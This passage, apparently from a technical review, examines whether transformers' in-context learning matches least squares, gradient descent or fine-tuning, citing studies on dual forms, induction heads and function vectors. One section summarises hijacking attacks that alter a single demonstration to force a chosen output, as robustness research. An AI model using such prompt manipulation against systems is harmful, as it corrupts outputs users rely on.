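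Hill and colleagues also looked at the network's final vectors at the input tokens of each prompt. On familiar prompts, these vectors varied mainly along two directions, which were almost the same for every prompt. On unfamiliar prompts, they varied along more directions, which changed from prompt to prompt. A statistical test based on the two main directions accepted 94% of held-out familiar prompts but only 19% of prompts from the unfamiliar subspace. For a network trained on all 20 dimensions, the test accepted more than 90% of both kinds.

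Prompts with a stronger signature also had lower errors. However, the researchers calculated this correlation over familiar and unfamiliar prompts together, so the difference between the two groups alone could produce it. The signature looks useful for detecting prompts that a model will handle badly, but it doesn't explain why the model fails. Hill and colleagues say they have not worked out how the signature arises in training.

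### Adversarial prompts

Researchers can also search for prompts that make a model fail, rather than choosing a shift in advance. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies hijacking attacks, in which an attacker changes one or more demonstrations to force a chosen answer. It proves that changing a single demonstration is enough to make a trained layer of linear attention output any number. GPT-2-style transformers were also vulnerable.

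One bad label can hijack both a transformer and least squares, so vulnerability alone doesn't distinguish them. A more useful test is whether the same attack works on both. Suppose an attacker wants the prediction 100 from the prompt 1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 → and can change only the second label. If the algorithm is one gradient step of size 0.1, the label has to be about 165.7, but least squares predicts 200 with that label. An attack tuned to one algorithm can therefore miss its target on another that shares the weakness.

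Anwar and colleagues found that attacks on the linear attention layer failed on GPT-2-style transformers. Attacks also transferred poorly between transformers and least squares. They transferred well between small transformers but poorly between larger ones that differed only in random seed and were about equally accurate on ordinary prompts. If the larger networks were all running least squares exactly, an attack on one would work on the rest.

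The researchers suggest that networks with the same architecture and training may learn different algorithms. The networks could also approximate the same algorithm with different errors, which an attacker searching for weak points would exploit. Poor transfer of attacks between networks is strong evidence against exact simulation, but weaker evidence that the networks differ on ordinary prompts.

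Anwar and colleagues also made transformers more robust by training them on attacked prompts. The robustness extended to attacks that changed more demonstrations than the training attacks did. A network that resists such attacks can't be running least squares, because least squares cannot discount an outlier.

### Regression without Gaussian data

A transformer that departs from least squares can also predict better than it. Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*, replaced the usual normal distributions with others. When the true coefficients came from an exponential distribution, which gives only positive values, the transformer did better than least squares and ridge regression on short and moderate-length prompts. Standard least squares assumes a coefficient of zero in any direction the demonstrations haven't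 covered, but the average coefficient in this experiment was 1. When the coefficients were spread evenly over a sphere, so that zero was the sensible guess, the transformer and least squares did about equally well.

When the noise was so heavy-tailed that its variance was infinite, the transformer improved with more demonstrations, but least squares and ridge regression did not. Cao and colleagues suggest that transformers adapt to the noise even though their training objective is squared error. But in this experiment, the researchers trained the models on absolute error, which is much less sensitive to outliers.

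The results also suggest that the transformer infers the distribution of the coefficients from the prompt. But if Cao and colleagues trained a separate model for each distribution, as they did when they varied the inputs, each model could have learned its distribution during training instead. In either case, the results are consistent with a network that has learned to predict well on its training distribution, and that matches least squares when least squares is the best predictor there. They are hard to reconcile with a network that has learned least squares as a general procedure. Cao and colleagues did not try to identify the algorithm.

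### Does approximate execution count?

Imprecision alone doesn't show that a network lacks an algorithm, since a program that rounds its numbers is still running its algorithm. The error floor near $10^{-8}$ is consistent with a network that runs a real algorithm with slightly wrong weights. Liu and colleagues found evidence that training is partly responsible for the imprecision. They replaced softmax attention with gated convolutions, which multiply numbers directly and can express gradient descent exactly. A 100-layer network of this kind with hand-set weights reached a squared error of $10^{-13}$, but when such networks were trained end to end on least-squares problems, they were no more precise than transformers.

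Training on the individual steps worked much better. Liu and colleagues gave three-layer networks the demonstrations and a current estimate of the coefficients, and trained them to output the gradient. The networks used gated convolutions or linear attention, which are called polynomial architectures because they only add and multiply. With an improved training procedure, the squared error fell to about $10^{-13}$. Ordinary code then repeatedly updated the estimate with the networks' outputs, as in gradient descent, and reached solutions almost as precise. They also trained gated convolutions to perform up to four steps at once, with an error of about $3 \times 10^{-10}$, but training became unstable beyond four.

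This shows that networks can learn a very accurate gradient step when someone specifies the step and supplies the loop, but not that a network trained only to give the final answer learns either one.

The results for the linear attention network also show that near-perfect accuracy on the training distribution does not prove that a model has learned the algorithm. The network was extremely accurate on familiar problems, and its architecture can represent the gradient step exactly, but its repeated updates diverged when the true coefficients were more than about four times their usual size. The gated convolutions held up much better.

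The scaling test contradicts the claim that standard transformers exactly simulate least squares, gradient descent or Newton's method. The match in outputs still holds to a few decimal places on familiar prompts, and less closely on moderately different ones. The claim that a single layer of linear attention performs one gradient step remains sound, because it is based on the trained weights and the layer's errors on rescaled inputs are those expected from its fixed step size.

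The remaining possibility is that deep softmax transformers approximately run a fast iterative method within a limited range. The layer-by-layer results make this plausible. A test would need to state the range and the permitted error in advance, then check whether changing an intermediate estimate changes later layers as the method predicts. None of these studies has done that for a deep softmax network on least squares.

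## Pretrained language models compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on examples of one task, which changes its weights. In-context learning uses the same kind of examples without changing the weights. Some researchers have nevertheless argued that a language model reading demonstrations does something equivalent to fine-tuning its own weights. This claim goes well beyond the results on linear regression, in which gradient descent adjusts a small model held in the transformer's activations, such as a slope, rather than the transformer itself.

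### The dual form

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix. Each time gradient descent trains the layer on an input $x_t$, it adds $e_t x_t^\top$ to the matrix. The error signal $e_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, multiplied by minus the step size. After $T$ updates from the starting matrix $W_0$, the output for a new input $x$ is

$$Wx = \Big(W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^T e_t x_t^\top\Big)x = W_0x + \sum_{t=1}^T e_t\,(x_t^\top x)$$

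The last sum is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals as values, and the new input as the query. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, call this the dual form of the layer and trace the mathematics to work by Aizerman and colleagues in 1964. The dual form is exact and applies to any linear layer inside a deep network.

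For the demonstrations 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, gradient descent starts from a slope of zero with a step size of 0.1. The error signals in the first step are 0.2 for the input 1 and 0.4 for the input 2. Multiplying each signal by its input and adding the results gives a new slope of 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.

Irie and colleagues used the dual form to examine which training examples a small network uses to process a new input. They also note that a layer can be written as attention in more than one way. In the example, a single stored pair with key 1 and value 1 gives the same slope as the two real pairs. Inferring gradient descent from attention therefore requires a separate reason to regard the values as error signals.

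### Implicit fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, applied the dual form in this reverse direction. They removed the softmax and the scaling factor from attention. If $x'_i$ are the demonstration tokens and the columns of $X$ are the tokens of the query text, the output for a query vector $q$ is then

$$\Big[\,W_V X (W_K X)^\top + \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top\Big]\, q$$

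The first matrix is what the head would use without demonstrations, and the sum is the change the demonstrations make. Dai and colleagues call the value vectors $W_V x'_i$ "meta-gradients", by analogy with error signals. They conclude that a GPT model implicitly fine-tunes itself by computing meta-gradients from the demonstrations and applying them to itself through attention.

This rewriting relies only on linear attention being a sum of products, so it works whatever the model has learned, even with random weights. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the value matrix subtracts each label from a starting prediction, so the values are real errors on a regression problem. The general rewriting does not require this. If the value matrix copied the inputs 1 and 2 instead of computing errors, the same algebra would give a "weight change" of 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, which does not depend on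 the labels.

Ren and Liu object that the comparison doesn't specify the loss or the training data. The linear version of the loss they supplied for softmax attention is $-\sum_i v_i^\top W k_i$, for keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, but its gradient likewise ignores the current predictions. The first matrix in the formula also isn't a set of weights in the usual sense, because it depends on the text of the query.

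### The similarity scores

Dai and colleagues also compared the two procedures in experiments with GPT models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on six classification data sets. They gave the models up to 32 demonstrations. To make fine-tuning as similar as possible to in-context learning, they updated only the key and value matrices and trained on each demonstration once, in the order of the prompt.

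| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that in-context learning also makes | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Cosine between the two changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Cosine between attention scores on the query's own tokens | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the demonstrations | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random attention |

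The first measure covers only the queries that a model gets wrong without demonstrations and right after fine-tuning. In-context learning was often much more accurate than fine-tuning. On SST-2, the smaller model scored 70.5% without demonstrations, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with demonstrations in the prompt. A method this accurate will get most of the covered queries right however it works. The measure also excludes the many queries that only in-context learning corrects.

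The other scores are above their baselines but low. A cosine of 0.186 corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees, and a rank correlation of 0.193 means the two procedures put about 60% of pairs of tokens in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Random noise is also an easy baseline to beat, because any two changes that push a model towards the same answers would probably be somewhat similar.

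As further support, Dai and colleagues added a running average of past value vectors to attention, by analogy with gradient descent with momentum, which uses a running average of past gradients. In a model with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the change also gives recent tokens more influence, which they note is already known to help language models, so the improvement is weak evidence that attention performs gradient descent.

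They acknowledge that standard attention, with its softmax, may work in a more complex way than their linear version.

### Untrained models as a baseline

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found problems with two of the measures. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each attention output to length one before calculating its change, which can make unrelated changes look similar. For example, if two unrelated random changes are perpendicular to the original output and each doubles the output's length, both differences after rescaling contain part of the original output with its sign reversed, and their cosine is 0.25 instead of 0. Without the rescaling, the average similarity fell from 0.187 to 0.102. The other measure compared the attention scores themselves, which can be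 alike simply because neither procedure changes them much, so Deutch and colleagues compared the changes in the scores instead.

They then ran the same tests on untrained models, which can't learn in context. One had entirely random weights. Another kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and the trained layer normalisation, which rescales vectors between layers, but its other weights were untrained. The table shows averages over five data sets.

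| Model | Similarity of changes in attention output | Similarity of changes in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Untrained except embeddings and normalisation | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

For attention outputs, the similarity doesn't depend on training. For attention scores, the trained model's similarity is higher, but much of its lead over the fully untrained model comes from a single data set, SST-5, where it scored 0.31 and the untrained model 0.05. The paper's abstract calls the untrained models' similarity scores comparable, which is more accurate for attention outputs than for attention scores.

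Deutch and colleagues also identified a difference in how information moves through the network. When a model processes a prompt, the output of layer 5, for example, depends only on the layers before it. In ordinary fine-tuning, the update to layer 5 depends on a gradient that passes back through all the later layers. A single forward pass can't use that gradient because it computes layer 5 before the later layers.

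To remove this difference, Deutch and colleagues designed a version of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction of the next token and learns only from its own error. Average similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for changes in attention output and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores, but it is still low. This method also makes larger updates, and they could not rule out that this explains the improvement.

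### Two hypotheses about gradient descent

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate two claims that researchers tend to conflate. The universal hypothesis is that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent for any transformer produced by ordinary pretraining and any well-defined task. The existential hypothesis is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make the two equivalent. Constructions and task-trained models support the existential hypothesis, but that hypothesis provides little support for the universal one.

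Their definition of equivalence compares a model that has the demonstrations in its prompt with a copy whose weights an algorithm has updated. If $M_{\Theta_0}$ is the original model, $S_1, \dots, S_N$ are the demonstrations, and $\Theta_S$ are the weights after the algorithm has trained on them, the two are equivalent if

$$M_{\Theta_0}(S_1, \dots, S_N, x) = M_{\Theta_S}(x)$$

for every set of demonstrations and every query $x$. Shen and colleagues call this algorithmic equivalence, but it compares only outputs, so it is a functional match. Failing this test still rules out an exact algorithmic match.

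They also doubt that the hand-built weights resemble those of real models. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices, and about 75% of those in the value matrix, to be zero. Far fewer entries in LLaMA's matrices are close to zero.

This mismatch is weaker evidence than it looks. If the coordinates of all the token vectors are rotated and the matrices are adjusted to match, a linear attention layer still computes the same function, but its matrices fill with nonzero numbers. A dense matrix could therefore implement the same construction. Shen and colleagues also object that the construction divides by the number of demonstrations, which fixed weights can't do when that number changes. Softmax attention might avoid this problem, because it divides by a sum that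 grows with the prompt.

### Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on the same demonstrations

To test the universal hypothesis directly, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B one, two, four or eight demonstrations from four data sets: AGNews (news topics), SST-2 (film reviews), and CB and RTE (whether one text implies another). They then fine-tuned the model on the same demonstrations for 200 passes and tested it without demonstrations in the prompt. In some runs they updated the whole model, and in others only the value matrix of a single middle or late layer.

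They compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on accuracy, the overlap between the ten most probable next tokens, and the probabilities of the shared tokens. As a baseline, they compared in-context learning with itself after reordering the demonstrations. In-context learning was usually more accurate than fine-tuning, and its outputs were closer to those it gave after reordering than to those of any fine-tuned model. With one demonstration, some version of fine-tuning came close to the accuracy of in-context learning on each data set, but the best version varied between data sets and the output probabilities still differed.

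Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On AGNews, its accuracy rose from 0.42 with 8 examples to 0.69 with 512. The gains on the other three data sets were between 0.26 and 0.33.

These results are good evidence against the universal hypothesis, since one clear counterexample is enough to refute it. They are weaker evidence against narrower claims. A model can easily overfit when fine-tuned for two hundred passes over eight examples, whereas Dai and colleagues made only one pass. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not search every subset of the weights for one whose updates match in-context learning.

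Even such a search might miss the update that the constructions describe, which is to a small linear model in the activations. Fine-tuning LLaMA's own value matrices is a different procedure, and Deutch and colleagues warn that papers use "gradient descent" for both.

### The order of the demonstrations

Shen and colleagues also make a simpler argument, based on the order of the examples. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples before each step, so their order can't matter, but language models often give different answers when the demonstrations are reordered. Under the definition above, equivalent procedures must be equally sensitive to order, so in-context learning can't be equivalent to full-batch gradient descent.

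The argument is valid, but it doesn't cover methods that update after each example. Suppose the demonstrations are 1 → 3 and 2 → 4, and the slope starts at zero. If gradient descent takes one step of size 0.1 on each demonstration, the prediction at 3 is 2.94 in this order and 3.06 in the reverse order. Deutch and colleagues make the same point and note that Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning was already sequential.

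Shen and colleagues tested two order-sensitive methods, stochastic gradient descent and Adam. With eight AGNews demonstrations in ten different orders, LLaMA's output probabilities varied considerably more under in-context learning than after either kind of fine-tuning. However, their earliest measurements of the fine-tuned models came after 20 passes, and sensitivity to order faded as training went on. A single pass would be a fairer comparison, since the model reads a prompt only once.

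Order sensitivity is a problem for the kernel and Bayesian comparisons as well as for gradient descent. A kernel smoother that ignores position gives the same answer in any order, as do the exchangeable Bayesian forecasters that the martingale tests were designed to detect. However, a model might approximate one of these methods while its position information distorts its answers, so the argument is stronger against exact equivalence than against a rough resemblance.

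### Context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a more general version of the claim that context acts like a weight update. Their result covers softmax attention and, with some additions, complete transformer blocks. It concerns the first weight matrix $W$ of the multilayer perceptron that follows an attention layer. Let $a$ be the attention output at the query without the demonstrations, and $a'$ the output with them. The aim is to find a change $\Delta W$ that has the same effect on the perceptron as the demonstrations:

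$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a'$$

Many matrices satisfy this equation if $a$ isn't zero. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

This matrix has rank one, meaning it is the product of a column and a row. For example, if $W$ is the identity, $a = (1, 0)$ and $a' = (1, 2)$, then $\Delta W$ has a 2 in the bottom left corner and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying $a$ by $W + \Delta W$ gives $(1, 2)$, which is $a'$.

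The formula holds for any $a$ and $a'$, so it also applies to untrained networks and when a recurrent network replaces attention. Dherin and colleagues state that their result is a mathematical equivalence and that the hardware never performs the update. They also show that adding demonstration tokens one at a time produces a sequence of updates that resembles gradient descent, but they concede that any sequence of additive updates can be written that way by choosing a suitable linear loss at each step. For suitably chosen weights in a linear attention layer, they recover one ordinary gradient step on least squares, as von Oswald and colleagues had.

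The most important difference from fine-tuning is that $\Delta W$ depends on the query. A fine-tuned model uses the same weights for every new input, as Shen and colleagues' definition requires. The rank-one update generally has to be recalculated for each query, so it doesn't meet that definition.

Dherin and colleagues therefore tested whether one fixed weight update could replace a given context. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, they fitted a single update to the exact updates for up to 100 queries. With more queries, the fitted update worked better on new ones and came close to the accuracy of the model with the full context. Unlike the identity, this experiment could have failed. In another linear regression test, the exact updates also pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples.

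Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the formula to every token position and to blocks after the first, and included the layer normalisation that real transformers use. In these blocks, a bias vector has to change along with the matrix. They checked the result on a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression and left models trained on language to future work.

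### Induction heads

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a language model responsible for in-context learning by disabling or replacing them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* had already described induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what came next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presents evidence that these heads are the main source of in-context learning in small attention-only models. Disabling most other heads seemed to increase in-context learning, by the paper's measure. The paper's explanation is that disabling them made ordinary prediction worse, so there were more tokens that the context could help predict.

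An induction head is close to a kernel smoother, because it averages whatever followed the matching tokens. It fits the fine-tuning account less well, because a single head doesn't calculate an error or correct one. But literal copying can't explain much of what language models do. In the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", neither "chien" nor the answer, "dog", has appeared before.

### Function vectors

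Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found heads that carry information about the task as a whole. They worked as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Run the model on prompts with shuffled labels, which no longer show the task clearly.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
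4. Repeat this for every head and a range of tasks, and select the heads with the largest average effect.
5. For each task, add up the selected heads' average outputs. The sum is the function vector.

Todd and colleagues selected 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, then added the function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only queries the model answers correctly when given ten proper demonstrations.

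| Model | No demonstrations (%) | No demonstrations, with vector (%) | Shuffled labels (%) | Shuffled labels, with vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence about what a word "usually means", it gave the word's opposite 0.3% of the time without the vector for opposites and 67.7% of the time with it.

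Todd and colleagues found that adding the vector in the late layers had much less effect, and they conclude that it triggers a task which later layers must still carry out. This makes sense for a task such as naming capital cities, since a model cannot infer the capital of Peru from other countries' capitals, however many are in the prompt.

These results fit the Bayesian comparison fairly well, because the model seems to identify a task from the demonstrations and then apply what it already knows, as in Xie and colleagues' theory. The results are not evidence of exact Bayesian inference, which would also require the vector to represent several possible tasks, weighted by their probability, when the demonstrations are ambiguous.

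Function vectors, like the vector that Yang and colleagues inserted, are harder to reconcile with a kernel smoother over the demonstrations, because one vector serves every query. Fine-tuning also makes one change for all queries, and Dherin and colleagues suggest that the vector part of their update corresponds to function vectors. But adding the same vector everywhere is a much simpler change than fine-tuning usually makes. The tasks in these experiments were also mostly ones that would have appeared in the pretraining data. For a new linear function, the vector would have to contain the coefficients, and the model would still need a way to calculate them.

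Function vectors and induction heads seem to be largely separate mechanisms. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports little overlap between the heads responsible for each, with the function-vector heads slightly deeper in the network. The separation isn't complete, since heads of each kind also scored fairly high on the measure for the other. From experiments that disabled each kind, the paper concludes that function-vector heads drive in-context learning.

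The exact set of heads may matter less than it first appeared. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selected heads by how far their outputs on a task depart from their usual average. On one language task, only two of its ten heads were also among the causal method's ten, yet the vector built from its heads' average outputs scored 0.40, compared with 0.27 for the causal method's vector.

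### Algorithms for hidden Markov data

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai (a different Dai), Gao and colleagues (2026) both compared outputs and intervened on a pretrained model. They generated sequences from hidden Markov models with four hidden states, in 75 settings that varied the number of symbols and the randomness of the states and symbols. Twelve open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters predicted the next symbol from sequences of up to 4,096 symbols, without fine-tuning.

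The models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal forecaster that knows the true probabilities and infers the hidden state. No practical algorithm matched them in every setting. Three families came close in at least some:

- **Linear n-gram methods** predict the next symbol from a weighted sum over the last few symbols.
- **Nonlinear n-gram methods** do the same with combinations of those symbols.
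- **Spectral methods** estimate how often pairs and triples of symbols occur and use these frequencies to keep track of the hidden state.

Dai, Gao and colleagues proved that a transformer can implement all three algorithms, so such proofs can't show which one a trained model uses. They then examined the internal states of Qwen3-1.7B. For each algorithm, they trained a probe to recover a quantity that the algorithm would calculate. They also ran interchange interventions between pairs of sequences.

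Evidence from probes and interventions sometimes disagreed. In one setting, the hidden state changes slowly and the symbols are noisy, so a good forecaster has to combine many observations. Probes could easily recover a forecast based on the last symbol alone, but changing that forecast inside the model had almost no effect on its prediction. In another setting, the latest symbol nearly reveals the hidden state, and the same intervention worked almost as well as changing the ideal forecaster's belief. An induction head would supply this one-symbol forecast, so the model may depend on such heads only when simple statistics are enough.

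Another model, OLMo-2-1B, performed poorly on the task. Probes could still recover the ideal belief from its activations, but even replacing the whole state at the last position didn't steer its predictions.

The n-gram methods had the strongest causal effect in both settings, and Dai, Gao and colleagues conclude that language models use approximations resembling gradient descent over a short window of recent symbols. Their evidence for the short window is better than their evidence for gradient descent. Their interventions change the n-gram algorithm's score for each possible next symbol. That score is almost the answer, so changing it should change the output however the model calculated it. Changing the coefficients that the algorithm learns from the sequence would be a more specific test, but they report only probes for those. Their linear n-gram family also includes both ridge regression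 and gradient descent, so a match with the family doesn't identify which method fits the coefficients.
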